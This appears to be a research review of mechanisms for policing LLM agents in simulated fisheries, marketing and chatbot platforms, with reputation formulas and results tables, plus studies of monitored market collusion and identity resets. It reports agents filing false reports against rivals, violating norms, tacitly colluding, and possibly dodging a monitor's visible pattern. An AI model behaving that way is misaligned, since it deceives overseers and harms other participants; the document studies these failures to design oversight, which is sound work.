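In the fishery, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from GovSim, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported agents that had violated a norm, probably because accurate reports benefited the reporter more than false ones. The lake holds 3,000 fish, and the stock can grow by at most 225 a round, or about 11 for each of the 20 agents. An agent may take up to 100. Removing an agent that takes 100 therefore leaves far more fish for the others, including the reporter, than removing one that takes 11. On social media, by contrast, removing any competitor frees up votes, however honest its posts were.

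Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents adapted their reports to the incentives. However, the environments also differ in what agents can see. Every agent in the fishery sees what the others caught, while a marketing agent sees only the most popular posts, so violations may have been easier to recognise in the fishery. Hiding the catches in some runs could separate the two explanations.

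The incentive also didn't restrain every bad agent. Agents that Ye and Steinhardt had prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too. When the platform acted on every report, most agents were gone within three rounds, before overfishing could have much effect.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. To see how they differ, suppose B reports A, which has done nothing wrong, and any check finds no violation:

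| Mechanism | What happens to A | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal on any report | Removed | Nothing |
| Removal after checking | Stays | Nothing |
| Removal of mistaken reporters | Stays | Removed |
| Reputation-weighted reports | Stays | Reputation falls from 0.67 to 0.50 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | Stays | Reputation falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |

In the last four, a small language model checks the reported agent's latest actions against the norms and reads the reporter's reason. If it finds a clear violation, the platform removes the reported agent.

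Checking protects A, but B can file another false report in the next round without penalty, and the platform has to spend resources on every check. Removing B solves both problems, but the same rule would also remove an honest agent that makes one mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects.

The reputation mechanisms instead keep a record of each reporter. Let *v* be the number of B's reports that the checker has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. Under the simple rule, B's reputation is:

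```
reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)
```

A new agent has *v* = *f* = 0, so its reputation starts at 2/3. The constants 2 and 3 have the same effect as two earlier valid reports and one false one, so a single report doesn't push the agent's reputation all the way to 0 or 1.

When agent B reports agent A, the platform adds B's reputation to a suspicion score for A. It checks A only when the score reaches 2/3. It then updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed to the score and resets the score to zero. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an agent with a worse record must be combined with others.

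The escalating rule makes each false report count for more than the last:

```
reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + ... + f))
```

Ye and Steinhardt set the factor *k* to 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. Suppose B starts at 2/3 and makes two false reports:

```
Simple rule:      2 / (3 + 2)      = 0.40
Escalating rule:  2 / (3 + 3 + 6)  = 0.17
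```

B now reports A for a violation that really happened. Under the simple rule, A's suspicion score rises to 0.40, and one more report from an agent with the same record would trigger a check. Under the escalating rule, the score rises to only 0.17, and it would take four such reports. If C, a new agent, has also seen the violation, its report triggers the check immediately under either rule. But if B is the only witness, A can go longer without a check because B's reports count for less.

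The rules also differ in how many valid reports it takes to make up for false ones:

| False reports | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3, simple rule | Escalating rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 330 |

In general, an agent needs 2*f* valid reports under the simple rule and 3*f*(*f* + 1) under the escalating one. If half of an agent's reports are false, its reputation settles at 0.50 under the simple rule. It would settle at 0.25 if every false report had a weight of 3. Under the escalating rule, the agent's reputation keeps falling towards zero, so the platform gives the agent less and less attention.

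### No mechanism won everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt ran each mechanism in 12 settings, which combined the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. They scored it by how much faster it removed violators than compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. If removals proceed at a steady pace, a score of 3 means that the share of violators removed is always three times the share of compliant agents removed. These are averages over eight runs, with the best score for each setting in bold:

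| Setting | Any report | After checking | Mistaken reporters removed | Simple reputation | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, mild prompt | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, medium prompt | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, strong prompt | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
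| Chatbots, mild prompt | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, medium prompt | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, strong prompt | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, mild prompt | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery, medium prompt | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, strong prompt | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

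The escalating rule came first in four settings, second in seven and third in one, and never scored below 1.77. Removing mistaken reporters came first in five settings and had a slightly higher average score (3.03 compared with 2.76), but its results varied far more. It did very well when bad agents filed so many false reports that they were soon removed. In the chatbot setting with fine-tuned agents, it scored only 0.72, so compliant agents fared worse than they would have under random removal.

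A platform that knew its bad agents were filing false reports on a large scale could therefore remove mistaken reporters. A platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will have has good reason to prefer the escalating rule, because a wrong guess does less harm under that rule. In eight of the 12 settings, the escalating rule also needed less checking than the mechanism that checks every report, but in the setting that required the most checking it needed 71% more.

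Small differences in the table are unreliable. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of *k*, they repeated the chatbot setting with the mild prompt using four runs instead of eight. With *k* still at 3, the score was 3.13 instead of 3.93. It rose to 6.61 with *k* at 5 and fell to 3.64 with *k* at 7, a pattern they attribute to chance. The escalating rule's third-place finish, 0.01 behind the simple rule, is therefore no evidence that it was worse in that setting. Its lead over removal on any report is much more reliable, since it scored higher in all 12 settings.

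### Honest mistakes, fallible judges and a single penalty

Half of the simulated agents were disposed to be good and half to be bad. Real agents fall between these extremes, and an owner can change an agent's program at any time. The scoring also labels an agent a violator if a judge finds one clear violation in the whole run, so a single careless post counts as much as constant deception.

The escalating rule also penalizes honest agents that report often. Suppose C is right nine times out of ten. After 20 reports, two of them mistaken, its reputation is still 2/3, but it falls to 0.60 after 30 reports and 0.36 after 100, because the tenth mistake counts ten times as much as the first. Simulations of 15 rounds are probably too short to show this problem. A platform could let old mistakes expire, but old abuse would then expire too.

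Ye and Steinhardt check every report with a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, because a larger one would cost too much to run each time. If the checker misses a violation, an honest reporter loses reputation. A larger model, GPT-5 mini, judged the results afterwards. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some reports that the study counts as false may have been accurate. The study didn't test agents that try to mislead the checker.

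The platform removes an agent after its first confirmed violation and has no lighter penalty for violations, although its penalties for false reports escalate. In Ostrom's long-lasting fisheries, the first sanction was light. The platform also has no appeals, although appeals helped wrongly accused members in Pitt and colleagues' simulations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future platforms could suspend agents temporarily or make their posts less visible. Mistaken penalties would then do less harm, but agents would also risk less by committing violations.

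They also suggest that a platform could get better reports by requiring each agent to review another agent chosen at random from time to time, or by paying a small bonus for accurate reports. It could also consider whether the reporter competes directly with the agent it accuses. None of the five mechanisms does this, so a new agent's report against its closest rival has the same weight as one against a stranger.

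### Enforcement from public records

A platform doesn't need agents to report one another if violations leave enough public evidence. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, choose how much to produce of two goods. The more they produce of a good, the lower its price. The firms can collude without communicating by each specialising in a different good.

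The researchers compared three conditions:

- The firms had no rule against collusion.
- Their prompts contained a written prohibition, but nobody enforced it.
- An institution enforced the prohibition. One program looked for signs of collusion in public data on quantities, prices and market shares. Another moved the firm from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It could apply only sanctions that the published rules listed, and it recorded every step in a log that allows additions but no changes. Firms could also return to good standing.

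The study scored collusion on a scale from 0 to 4 by comparing each firm's specialisation and each market's concentration with what independent competitors would choose. With no rule, the average was 3.1, and half of the 90 runs reached the most severe level. With the institution, the average was 1.8, and 5.6% of runs were severe. The written prohibition alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

These are large differences over six combinations of models, so the evidence that enforcement worked in this market is fairly strong. The evidence about why it worked is weaker. The firms under the institution also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it, and these reminders may have had an effect of their own. The institution and the study also both checked for market division, so a firm that learned to avoid the visible pattern would have scored well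 even if its customers were no better off.

The institution deters collusion under the same condition that applies to a fine, where the gain is the extra profit from collusion. The study's version of this condition leaves out mistaken sanctions, although an innocent firm might look guilty if it specialises for ordinary business reasons.

The two proposals make these assumptions:

| | Ye and Steinhardt | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues |
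|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Agents' reports, which a model checks | Public market data |
| Identity | Each agent keeps one number throughout | Two known firms |
| Records | Counts of each agent's valid and false reports | Published rules and a permanent log of cases and sanctions |
| Who decides | The platform | The institution's programs |

Public records avoid the need to rely on reports from agents with a stake in the outcome, but they help only if they show the violation. A false claim about a product may look like any other post until someone who knows the product reads it. Both proposals also rely on a central operator that the agents trust, and on agents being unable to discard their histories.

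### Starting again under a new name

Suppose B has made two false reports and has a reputation of 0.17. It would need 18 valid reports to return to 2/3, but if it could rejoin as a new agent, it would start at 2/3. The platform could start newcomers lower, for example at 1/3, but then a single report from an honest newcomer would no longer trigger a check.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this problem with an economic model of markets in which agents can replace their identities. Each agent weighs the future income from its good reputation against what it could gain by cheating once and starting again under a new identity. Suppose a good reputation brings an agent 10 more a month than a newcomer earns, a new identity costs 5, and rebuilding the reputation takes six months. If the gap stays at 10 throughout, cheating costs the agent 65 (six months at 10,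 plus 5), so a fraud worth 50 is unprofitable. If rebuilding took three months, cheating would cost only 35, and the same fraud would be profitable.

A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct can close the gap. With a deposit of 20, the fraud costs 55 and is again not worth committing. However, honest agents have to tie up the same money, and someone still has to decide whether misconduct occurred. Gatta and colleagues offer a theoretical model rather than data on how agents behave, but they point to a practical example in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It can keep a public history for each identity, but its users can create new identities cheaply.

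*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identity for each agent, linked to the person or organisation that owns it. Reputation depends on this link, because an owner could otherwise retire a distrusted agent and launch an identical one with a clean record. The link would allow the new agent to inherit the old one's record, but owners would have to give up some privacy.

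The same document calls for logs of each agent's actions and messages, so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats keeping such logs as a norm, so an agent that kept none would commit a violation even if it had done nothing else wrong. Logging need not add much delay. In tests that *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes, checking an action before it ran and recording it in a tamper-evident form took a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

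Such a log can show what an agent said, but not whether it was true. If A signs a false report of its catch, the group still needs an inspection at the jetty or a neighbour who saw the fish and has no reason to lie.
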